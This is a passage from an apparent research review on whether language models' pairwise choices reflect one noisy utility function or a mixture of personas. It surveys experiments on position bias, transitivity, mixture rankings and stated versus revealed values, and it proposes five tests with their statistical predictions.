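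If a model is a mixture of personas and half of them favour x, it should choose x about half the time whichever order the options appear in, rather than always in one order and never in the other. Many of the even splits in these two models' pooled answers are therefore not random draws between opposed personas, unless swapping the options also changes which persona answers.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models express indifference between two options by answering with the same letter in both orders. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money, it answers "A" in both orders if the sum is \$3,000, but consistently takes the money at \$10,000 and the car at \$1,000. They also find that utilities predict held-out choices better if they average over the two orders, and count this as strong evidence of indifference. But averaging would improve the predictions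 whatever caused the models to favor a letter, because it removes a bias that the utility model has no term for.

The car example is nearly a sweetening test, but its steps are too large. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and \$3,000, \$3,100 should be enough to make it take the money in both orders. If it kept answering "A" from \$2,000 to \$6,000, it might have no ranking over that range, or it might have one utility function and add a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first, like the agent that swaps only for a minimum gain. Testing three amounts isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

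Buchanan and Foster measure the bias by asking models to choose between two copies of each of 170 portfolios. They score models from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model splits the probability evenly between the two letters, as an unbiased model would. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, including all five proprietary ones. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it put more than 99% of the probability on one letter on average. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.836, or a split of about 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster report that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so, and they correct for it elsewhere by averaging over both orders.

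With that correction, one utility function describes the portfolio choices very well. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever the menu included one. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the triples that could have formed a cycle were transitive. A utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open-weight models' logits. However, the task is narrow, because two numbers describe each option and characters who accept those numbers can disagree about little except how much risk is worth taking.

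The models did worst when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to the other two, which should not affect the choice between the original pair. With a single utility and softmax noise, the relative odds of choosing each of the two stay the same whatever other options are offered. They also stay the same for a mixture of personas with firm preferences and fixed weights, because no persona would switch to the inferior portfolio. But the odds changed in every model. Gemma 4 31B's average score on this test corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a factor of about 1.2.

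Buchanan and Foster suspect that position bias is behind these shifts too, but the two scores correlate at only about 0.24 across their twelve models. Whatever the cause, the strength of a model's preference depends on the menu, so on the persona reading, the weights on the personas would have to change with the question.

### A test on jokes, pedestrians, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices of seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, fit a single ranking. They used four sets of 50 items. The models said which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's judgments about what a self-driving car should do. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs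 in each set, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. The researchers sampled answers at each model's default temperature, and if a model reasoned first, they used only its final choice.

Their test takes three items in order of average win rate. It measures how far the rate of choosing the first over the third falls below the level strong stochastic transitivity requires. They compared the average shortfall with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets, in which the choice rate between two items depended only on the gap between their average win rates.

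Chawla and colleagues rejected the single ranking in nearly every case, and the effect remained when they held the wording and order fixed. Its size varied widely. For pedestrians, OLMo 3 7B's typical shortfall was 9.2 percentage points larger than in the simulated data. For cities, Qwen 3.6 35B's was only 0.02 points larger. That difference was also statistically significant, but it is small enough that it could come from error in the approximation used in the simulations, which works best when items have similar scores.

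Unequal noise could still explain these violations, but it could not explain majority cycles, which would also rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. But 50 items make 19,600 triples, and sampling error in nearly even comparisons will produce some apparent cycles. Cycles would rule out unequal noise only if they were more common than sampling error would make them.

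### Counting the rankings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own share of random answers. They summarise the weights $\pi_k$ of these components by an effective number:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big).$$

Two equally weighted components give a value of 2, and two weighted 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The table shows the estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure failed its convergence checks.

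| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Some of the pedestrian rankings are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has only one, which puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The human answers have three components, with an effective number of 2.57. Several components are to be expected, since the answers came from many people. The main one, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.68). The second, with 26%, puts doctors and executives above children and pregnant women, and the third is unrelated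 to Gemma 4's ranking. Gemma 3 12B has two components, which match neither of the two main human ones and which Chawla and colleagues could not interpret clearly.

An effective number of 4.89, among the highest in the table, means nearly equal weights on all five components. Five is the most the mixture model allows and more than the method recovers well. The highest entries are best read as showing only that the mixture model can't describe the choices with a few rankings, which would also be true if the choices didn't come from a mixture of rankings at all.

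Chawla and colleagues then checked whether the extra rankings improve prediction. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the remaining pairs, predicted the hidden choice rates, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without random answers. The gains were largest for pedestrians and half-lives and small or absent for cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to the cities and jokes fits having nearly a single component, but by their own estimates four of the seven models have more than two effective components for cities. The extra rankings therefore seem to add little predictive power for cities even when the method finds them.

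Neither of the rival models lets noise vary from item to item. The mixture has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for a plain Bradley–Terry ranking, and the extra parameters could let it imitate unequal noise. Testing on hidden pairs guards against fitting accidents of the sample, but it doesn't rule this out. If a language model's choices really are noisier for some items than others, the same pattern will appear in the hidden pairs, and a mixture that has fitted it will predict them better. It would be much more informative to compare the mixture with a single ranking that has a separate variance for each item, as in Mazeika and colleagues' model, which would need only about 100 parameters.

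### Several rankings where no values are at stake

The results for cities and isotope half-lives are the most serious problem for reading these components as personas. Averaged over the seven models, the effective number of components is 2.8 for pedestrians, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for cities and 2.0 for jokes. If the components were value systems, one would expect the fewest for the two factual questions, since these have correct answers, but jokes have the fewest even though they depend entirely on taste.

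Chawla and colleagues call the factual components "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranks it 41st among the 50 cities, and two other components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Triples that include Denver violate strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

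This looks very much like the case where a single noisy utility fails a sweetening test because one option is badly judged. A model with a single ranking and a very unsteady estimate of Denver's size would produce violations around Denver without a second ranking of the other 49 cities. The components could instead be characters with different beliefs about Denver, but a difference in belief would not give the model several utilities. Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as plural values when the task concerns values and as confusion when it concerns facts. The statistical method gives the same kind of result in both cases, so the distinction comes entirely from the subject matter.

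The number of components is also only weakly related to the size of the violations it is meant to explain. OLMo 3 7B has one of the largest shortfalls in the study for half-lives, at 7.7 percentage points, yet the mixture gives it only one component on that task. Gemma 4 31B has a shortfall of 3.3 points for pedestrians and also gets one component. A single Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies strong transitivity, even with random answers mixed in, so a one-component mixture can't explain these violations. Across the 27 combinations of model and task for which Chawla and colleagues report both numbers, the correlation between the shortfall and the effective number of components is only about 0.3.

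Part of the reason may be that the two analyses use different data. The transitivity test controls for wording and order, but Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture to each pair's total wins across all four wordings and both orders. Two of the wordings assign the model a role, which for jokes is a professional comedian. If the comedian prefers different jokes from the default Assistant, the pooled answers will contain two rankings because the experimenters asked two characters. Fitting the mixture separately for each wording would show how many components remain.

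Besides the problem of correlated noise, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their components lack independent validation. Their experiment shows that seven open-weight models make systematic choices that a single ranking with equal noise doesn't predict, but it doesn't yet connect those choices to characters, or even to values.

### Utilities for simulated politicians

When the prompt assigns a persona, it is clearer which persona is answering. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and fitted a separate utility to each politician's choices. They used over 30 political figures and party averages to map political values across 150 policy proposals. Among the politicians whose utilities they compared in pairs, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were the most alike, with a correlation of 0.98, and Sanders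 and Donald Trump were the least alike, with a correlation of 0.13.

These correlations give a rough idea of how large the gaps in a unanimity relation might be. If two personas' utilities are jointly normal across outcomes, a correlation of 0.98 means they order about 94% of pairs the same way, and 0.13 means about 54%. A set containing only the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then leave about 6% of pairs unranked, while one containing only the simulated Sanders and Trump would leave about 46%. The size of the gaps in a mixture therefore depends heavily on which personas it contains.

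A single model simulated all of these politicians, and it may exaggerate or understate the real differences between them. Every prompt also named the politician, so these rankings may not affect the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

### Letting models decline

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models the option of not choosing. They used a list of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that an earlier research team had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In one part, each model said which of two values should generally take priority, which gives a ranking of its stated values. In the other, it chose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, which gives a ranking of the values revealed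 by the model's choices.

When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons between stated values, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually picked an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B declined to pick one in nearly every case. Allowing only two answers can therefore make models look far more decided, and some of the decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues found may come from the format of their questions.

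Declining to choose doesn't establish that two options are incomparable, though. An indifferent agent would naturally answer "equal", and "depends" is a sensible answer to a question that leaves out details. Someone with a complete ranking of every concrete situation could still say that it depends whether truthfulness should come before privacy. A refusal to choose in a dilemma is better evidence because the prompt describes the situation, but training may have taught a model to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Mahajan and colleagues did not use sweetening, which means slightly improving one option, to distinguish indifference from incomparability.

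A rank correlation measured how closely the stated ranking of values matched the revealed one, after all the "equal" and "depends" answers were dropped. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

| Stated values | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
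| May decline | May decline | near zero or negative for many models |

Correlations are higher in the middle row than in the top row, which suggests that the comparisons a model makes when it can decline predict its behaviour better than those it makes only when forced to choose. This would be expected if the model had settled views on some pairs but not others. The unsettled pairs could be ties, gaps or weak preferences. The low correlations in the bottom row are weaker evidence, because some models declined so many dilemmas that few choices were left for ranking the values.

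The protocol also affects conclusions about capability. Among the sixteen models with scores on an index of general capability, more capable models had a closer match between stated and revealed values when they could decline only on the stated side (a correlation of 0.58). There was no clear relation in the other two arrangements.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told the model to follow it strictly. If one stable utility lay behind both kinds of answer, this should have improved the match between them, or at least not worsened it. It often made the match worse, including for every Claude model they tested. However, most dilemmas involve several values to different degrees, so a list of 16 values is a crude description of a utility function, and the result is only mild evidence against a single utility.

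None of these experiments tests for a mixture of personas. Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible, which hides any minority persona.

### Incomparability in someone else's preferences

A model may have incomplete preferences but fail to recognise them in a description of other agents, or the reverse. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested recognition in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* by giving four models a description of some agents' preferences and asking questions that the description didn't always answer.

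Some questions asked the models to compare bundles of items, given only a ranking of the single items. Suppose someone ranks four fruits, from best to worst, as apple, pear, plum, fig. An apple and a fig are neither better nor worse, item by item, than a pear and a plum, so the ranking doesn't determine which bundle the person prefers. In such cases, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

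In another task, Hosseini and colleagues listed some comparisons and asked whether one item was preferred to another. The correct method is to look for a chain of comparisons connecting the two items and call the pair incomparable if no chain exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to commit to an answer even when there was no chain. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and called connected pairs incomparable. Language models therefore do not all overlook incomparability.

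These errors concern reasoning about a described agent, so they aren't direct evidence of whether the model's own choices have gaps, but they matter to anyone who asks a model to report its own gaps. When Hosseini and colleagues added "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers, models recognised unanswerable questions more often on some tasks. With the partial rankings, this option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to pick it even when the answer followed from the information given. A "no preference" option could have the same effect in a choice experiment. How often a model picked it would then depend partly on how readily the model uses such options, as well as on its preferences.

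### The models behind these results

| Study | Models | Among the most capable or recent |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 (an appendix lists 33) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 24 | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4, several Claude models |
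| Hosseini and colleagues | 4 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

None of these experiments tested the leading systems of autumn 2026. The proprietary models in Mazeika and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all released considerably stronger models since. The only study to fit several rankings used models small enough to run on one or two graphics processors.

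This matters because preferences may change with scale. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles and better-fitting utilities in larger models. If that trend has continued, today's leading models make fewer choices that a single ranking can't explain, leaving less for a mixture of personas to explain. The seven models Chawla and colleagues tested show no clear trend of this kind. Gemma 4 31B has a single component in three of the four tasks, but so does the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B.

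Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, so findings about one-letter answers, including the strong position bias, may not apply to them.

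## How to test the persona reading directly

A direct test has to link the splits in a model's ordinary answers to characters who disagree. Five tests could do this. Researchers have carried out parts of the first and fifth, and have studied some of the behaviour the second depends on. The third and fourth are proposals derived from the theory, as are nearly all the numerical predictions.

All five tests need the same precautions. The experimenter samples at a temperature of 1, because a lower one hides minority personas, uses a single wording that assigns no role, and replaces "A" and "B" with random labels. The experimenter also reports the two presentation orders separately and counts a split as even only if it is even in each order, because a strong position bias can produce an even split when the orders are pooled.

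### Test 1: predict the splits from prompted personas

The experimenter chooses a list of outcomes and a few personas in advance, prompts the model to answer as each persona, and fits a utility function to each persona's choices. The unanimity relation consists of the pairs that all these functions rank the same way. The experimenter then removes the persona prompts and asks about the same pairs. If the model's ordinary answers come from a mixture of these personas, it should answer consistently on the unanimous pairs and give mixed answers on the others.

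A single noisy utility predicts split choices between outcomes with similar scores, while a mixture of characters predicts them between outcomes that the characters rank differently. These predictions often coincide because outcomes that characters dispute tend to have middling average scores, so the useful pairs are those for which the predictions differ. Suppose an agent has the single utility v, the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, with the Bradley–Terry noise from the earlier example. B scores 0.15 higher than Q on v, and A+ scores 0.10 higher than A, so the agent chooses B over Q in 82% of trials and A+ over A in 73%. An equal mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ chooses B over Q in half of trials and A+ over A in all of them.

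The experimenter can score the two accounts on hidden pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did. With six personas whose utilities are already fixed, the mixture has only five free weights, while the obvious alternative, one utility with a separate variance for each outcome, has about 98 free parameters for 50 outcomes. This comparison somewhat favors the mixture, because the mixture also draws on all the prompted answers. A better-matched alternative takes a weighted average of the same six utilities and adds noise. Both models then use the same measurements and differ only in whether each answer comes from one persona or from all six combined.

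About half of this test has already been done. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for the default Assistant and for six prompted personas, and the Assistant's utilities were stable. When they removed any one of their five task sources and refitted the utilities, the new scores for the remaining tasks correlated at 0.93 or higher with the old ones. They didn't compute which pairs the personas agree on, or predict where the unprompted model's answers split. Chawla and colleagues did predict hidden pairs, but they inferred the rankings from the unprompted answers, so their results don't show that the rankings correspond to characters.

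The main confound is that a prompted persona may differ from any that appears spontaneously. How an experimenter installs a persona may matter a good deal. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on one prompted persona's preferences partly predicted another's, but they found essentially no transfer between Qwen-3.5-122B's default Assistant and a sadistic persona created by further training. Model size, rather than the way the persona was installed, might explain the lack of transfer, since fine-tuned characters on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did show some.

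An experimenter can reduce the problem by taking the personas from the model's own behaviour. The model explains each of its unprompted choices, the experimenter groups the explanations by the concerns they mention, and each group becomes a persona prompt. The explanations may be rationalisations, but they only have to suggest candidate personas. Chawla and colleagues similarly suggest checking their components by looking at the topics in models' written reasoning. A failed prediction could still just mean that the experimenter picked the wrong personas, so this test can support the persona reading much better than it can refute it.

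### Test 2: ask two questions in one conversation

Suppose a model has two equally likely personas, one bold and one cautious. The experimenter asks whether to put some savings into shares or a bank account, and then, in the same conversation, whether to book an untried restaurant or a familiar one. Each persona picks its own side 90% of the time. If the same persona stays in force for both questions, the answers match, meaning that both are bold or both are cautious, with probability

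$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

If independent noise produces the splits, the answers match in 50% of conversations. More generally, if each persona picks its side with probability $r$, the match rate is $r^2+(1-r)^2$.

The personas' weights don't affect this match rate, but they do affect how often independent answers would match. If the bold persona has 80% of the weight, each answer is bold 74% of the time, and independent answers would match in about 62% of conversations. The experimenter should therefore use each question's rate of bold answers to calculate how often independent answers would match, and compare the observed match rate with that. The experimenter should also choose questions to which the model gives bold answers about half the time.

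#### How a persona could stay in force

Only the text carries over from one answer to the next, so the model has no separate memory of a persona chosen at the start. Software usually stores some intermediate results to save time, but the model would compute the same results again from the same text. The lack of a separate memory is why the object can change in the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe.

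Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this by telling 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asking in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had fixed a number and answered honestly, its "yes" rates for the ten questions would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when the range went up to 3 and 0.08 when it went up to 20.

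The first answer therefore has to reveal the persona. Before the conversation, the two personas are equally likely. After a bold first answer, Bayes' rule gives the bold persona a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9,$$

so the second answer is bold with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, which is again 0.82. A model that draws this inference from the text behaves exactly as if it remembered a persona. After two bold answers the odds are 81 to 1, and the next answer is bold 89% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use the same kind of calculation in their clustering method, which works out an annotator's likely type from a series of choices.

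A model may fail to infer the persona from its first answer, especially if that answer is a single letter. Its match rate would then be 50% even though a mixture of personas produced each answer. A null result therefore needs a positive control. The experimenter can show the model answers that a prompted persona gave earlier, without the persona's description, and check whether the model continues to answer as that persona would. Another control is to test the model described in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which was trained on survey data to predict each of a person's answers from that person's background and earlier answers. In effect, it samples a whole respondent one answer at a time. If the two-question test doesn't detect a link between such a model's answers, the test is too weak.

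Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could record its object in a hidden monologue, and a reasoning model could likewise describe a persona in its private reasoning. The experimenter should know whether that reasoning stays in the context for the next question, and run the test both with and without it.

#### Ruling out copying

The main confound is that a model may repeat the form of its first answer, most simply its letter, without inferring anything about a character. The experimenter can control for letter repetition by giving the bold answers the same letter in half of the conversations and different letters in the other half. Repeating letters then adds matches in one half and mismatches in the other, and the two cancel out.

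A model can also seem to stay in character by copying the tone of its earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025) reports an experiment in which models answered personality questionnaires with their earlier answers visible. They rated similar statements consistently, such as taking charge and trying to lead others, but struggled with opposite statements, such as distrusting people and trusting what people say, which a consistent person would rate in opposite ways. Some questions should therefore ask which option the model would rather avoid, so that staying in character requires an answer that looks like a reversal.

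A third control is to dictate the first answer. The user tells the model to reply with a particular letter to confirm that it understands the format, and then asks the second question. A copying model should follow the dictated letter about as strongly as a freely chosen one. Under the persona reading, the dictated letter should have little effect, because it is no evidence about who is speaking. The same logic applies to the experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, where training on insecure code stopped making a model malicious once the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

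The two questions should have no topic in common, because related beliefs can move together without any change of character. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that when researchers amplified one of a model's beliefs, a related belief rose with it, while an unimportant one stayed fairly stable. In *Beyond Demographics* (2024), giving an agent one of a person's opinions brought its views closer to that person's on nearby topics but not on distant ones. The 18 topics came from two independent clusters, one about partisan politics and one about ghosts, so people's views in one cluster reveal little about their views in the other. Faithful copies of those people would show no link either, so this result is not evidence against personas. The utilities from the prompted personas are a better guide than intuition to which unrelated questions a persona should connect.

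#### Asking in the other order

If the personas' weights don't depend on the questions, any given pair of answers should be just as common whichever question comes first. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) ran a similar check on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. They had Jev predict how members of an American survey panel had answered. In two cases with three questions each, they kept the first answer fixed and swapped the order of the other two questions. The distribution of answers changed both times.

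They also bound how closely any single distribution can match both orders. Let D be the share of probability that would have to move to turn one order's distribution into the other's. Any single distribution, including that of a fixed mixture of personas, then differs from at least one of the two by D/2 or more. Their experiment concerns predictions about other people, so it doesn't show that a model's own choices would fail the check.

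Another of Wu and Xiao's results suggests that models can infer too much from one answer. Among women who said they held traditional values, 62% had described men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but Jev's estimate was 20%. A model that becomes excessively bold after one bold answer could have a high match rate without having a balanced mixture of personas to begin with. In that case, the overall rate of bold answers to the restaurant question might change when the savings question comes first. With a fixed mixture, that rate stays the same once we average over the answers to the savings question.

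#### How many conversations

For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true match rate of p against a baseline of 50%, the number of conversations is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True match rate | How often each persona picks its side | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | 17 |
| 55% | 66% | about 780 |
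| 52% | 60% | about 4,900 |

Detecting fairly weak personas therefore takes a large experiment. Even 780 conversations about one pair of questions would establish a link only for that pair, so it is better to spread them over many pairs. If the provider reveals token probabilities and the answers are single tokens, the experimenter can calculate the match rate for each pair exactly, without sampling. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and wordings.

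### Test 3: offer a coin toss between disputed prizes

In this test, the experimenter finds options A, B and Q such that the model chooses A over Q half the time and B over Q half the time. The experimenter then offers a choice between Q and a fair coin toss that yields A or B. If the model has one noisy utility with independent, symmetric errors, A, B and Q must have the same average score. If that utility is an expected utility, the toss has that score too, so the model should split evenly again. In the running example, the toss scores higher than Q on both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so a mixture of the two should choose the toss nearly every time, whatever their weights.

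Large errors on particular options can't produce this result, because they can pull a choice rate towards one half but can't push it away from one half when the average scores are equal. Real measurements will be slightly off one half, say 55% for A over Q and 53% for B over Q. If the toss has errors of roughly the same size as its prizes, a single utility then predicts that the toss will be chosen over Q about 55% of the time or less.

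A mixture should produce a more distinctive pattern if Q improves in steps. The table shows this for an equal mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$, where Q has the same utility under both.

| Value of Q | A over Q | B over Q | Coin toss over Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.58 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The choices between Q and either prize don't change, while the choice between Q and the toss reverses completely. If the model had a single utility, and its errors were small enough for these improvements to affect its choices, it would choose A and B less and less often as Q improved.

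One confound is a taste for hedging. A single character who can't decide between A and B might like the toss as a compromise, and people sometimes choose to randomise. The experimenter can check for this by offering the toss against each of its prizes. No expected-utility maximiser prefers a toss to both of its prizes. The mixture should choose the toss over A only when the persona with $u_2$ answers, and over B only when the persona with $u_1$ answers, so it should choose the toss 50% of the time in each comparison. A model that likes hedging should choose the toss more than half the time in both.

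The model may also mishandle probabilities, for example by treating the lottery as if it gave both prizes. Changing the odds tests this. With Q at 0.35, a lottery with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B is worse than Q on $u_1$, and one with a 95% chance of A is worse on $u_2$. The mixture should therefore choose the lottery in 50% of trials when the chance of A is 20%, 100% when it is 50%, and 50% when it is 95%. A model that ignores the odds would choose the lottery equally often in all three cases.

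An even split on the toss would not refute every mixture, because some pairs of utilities with the same choices among sure outcomes don't both favour the toss. So the experimenter has to measure the personas' utilities first and select a toss that all of them prefer to Q. A few trials are then enough, because the predictions are far apart.

The result would also help distinguish several personas from one undecided Assistant. An undecided Assistant that satisfies Negative Dominance can't prefer the toss, since it prefers neither prize to Q. Lederman notes that the same conclusion follows from an even weaker principle, on which an agent can prefer a lottery to Q only if it can compare at least one of the prizes with Q. Neither principle stops the personas in the example from preferring the toss, because each of them prefers one of the prizes to Q.

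### Test 4: improve one option in small steps

In a sweetening test, the experimenter looks for two options, A and B, that the model chooses equally often, and an improved A+ that it chooses over A at least 95% of the time. A single utility with equal errors predicts that the model will also choose A+ over B at least 95% of the time, while a mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ predicts that it will still choose A+ over B only 50% of the time.

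The main confound is large noise in the model's estimate of B. As in the earlier example of a badly judged option, replacing A with A+ then changes the answer only in the rare trials where that estimate falls between the values of A and A+.

A longer series of improvements can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose each step adds 0.10 to A on both utilities. The mixture chooses A 50% of the time until A overtakes B on $u_2$ at the sixth step. For the noisy agent, suppose A and B have the same average score and the error on B is normal with a standard deviation of 1, which equals ten steps.

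| Steps | Equal mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ | One utility, large noise on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 3 | 50% | 62% |
| 6 | 100% | 73% |

The first step is nearly useless for this purpose because detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,570 trials on each pair. That is twice as many as for comparing a single rate with a known baseline, since the experimenter has to estimate both rates. After six steps, a few dozen trials are enough. But the sharp jump depends on having few personas. If many personas overtake B at different steps, the rate will climb smoothly and may look just like noise.

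Comparing B with other options helps in that case. Let D be an option of a different kind that every measured persona ranks slightly below B. If the model's judgment of B is noisy, its choice between B and D should also be close to even, but a mixture should choose B nearly every time. The experimenter can also give the model more information about B. If B is a job in an unfamiliar city, facts about rents and commuting should make a noisy judgment more consistent, but personas that want different things from a job will still disagree after accepting the same facts.

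### Test 5: let the model decline, then steer it

The last test has two parts. In the first, the experimenter lets the model decline to choose and records which pairs it declines. An undecided Assistant should decline to choose between A and B, and also between A+ and B. An indifferent one should call A and B equal but choose A+ over B. Personas with firm rankings should seldom decline either pair, because whichever persona answers has a preference. If the model often declines exactly the pairs on which the personas disagree, that would favour a single undecided character, or a committee that acts only on unanimous rankings, over a mixture that draws one persona at a time.

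Models differ greatly in how they use options such as "equal" and "depends", which confounds the test. When Mahajan and colleagues offered these options, Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends". Hosseini and colleagues found the opposite problem when they asked models about other people's preferences. The models almost never said that they couldn't decide between two incomparable bundles, though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. Describing the preferences in ordinary language instead of symbols made no difference.

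An experimenter therefore needs to check that the model uses the answer options correctly in easy cases. It should answer "equal" when two outcomes are identical, choose the better outcome when one is clearly better, and ask for more information when a crucial fact is missing. If it doesn't, we can't learn much from its answers about A and B. "Equal", "can't compare" and "need more information" should be separate options, since "depends" could mean either of the last two.

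For the second part, the experimenter steers the model towards one persona and measures whether the splits shrink. Strong steering will almost certainly shrink them, because a model told to be bold will give bold answers whether or not a bold persona was present before. Steering can therefore create a persona as well as favour an existing one, so gentle steering is more informative.

Suppose steering raises the weight w of the persona with $u_1$ and changes nothing else. That persona prefers A to Q, A to B, and Q to B, while the other has the opposite preference on each pair. All three choice rates should equal w at every strength of steering, and the model should still choose A+ over A every time. If steering instead changes the balance within a single blended utility, the three preferences reverse at different weights. A overtakes Q when $u_1$ has one sixth of the weight, A overtakes B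 at five ninths, and Q overtakes B at three quarters. Noise makes these reversals more gradual but doesn't make the rates equal.

Gilg and colleagues have already steered choices, but their method doesn't suit this test because adding their preference direction to a task makes the active persona favour that task and doesn't change which persona is active. On open-ended prompts, the same direction made an evil persona more evil and a contrarian more contrarian, but it did not make the Assistant evil. The direction had a large effect on choices only in Gemma-3-27B, and the methods they tried didn't work on Qwen-3.5-122B.

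A direction that separates characters, like the Assistant Axis, is more suitable. Marks and colleagues cite work in which adding internal features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm gave the Assistant those traits. For any direction, the experimenter should use a random direction of the same size as a control. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, the random direction had no effect.

Steering by prompt is easier but less reliable. Mahajan and colleagues got poor results with a list of 16 values. They compare these results with earlier work in which instructions improved models' agreement with a target ranking by about 23% for three values and only 4% for six. A persona prompt built around two or three values is therefore more likely to work than a long description.

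### What each explanation predicts

The table covers the case where the model chooses A+ over A nearly every time and, once the experimenter pools the two presentation orders, splits evenly between A and B, between A and Q, and between B and Q. "Factual confusion" means that the model has a rough and unsteady idea of how good B is.

| Explanation | Test 1: where splits occur | Test 2: matching answers | Test 3: coin toss over Q | Test 4: A+ over B | Test 5: allowed to decline | Test 5: gentle steering |
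|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy utility, equal errors | between close scores | 50% | 50% | nearly always | declines close pairs, if any | rates move by different amounts |
| Indifference | between tied outcomes | 50% | 50% | nearly always | answers "equal" | rates move by different amounts |
| Position bias | only after pooling the orders | 50% with positions balanced | depends on order | depends on order, unless the improvement outweighs it | no clear prediction | order still matters |
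| Factual confusion | around B | 50% | 50% | near 50% | asks for information | little effect; facts help more |
| Persona mixture | where personas disagree | 82% in the example | nearly always, if all personas favour it | near 50% | seldom declines | rates on disputed pairs move together |

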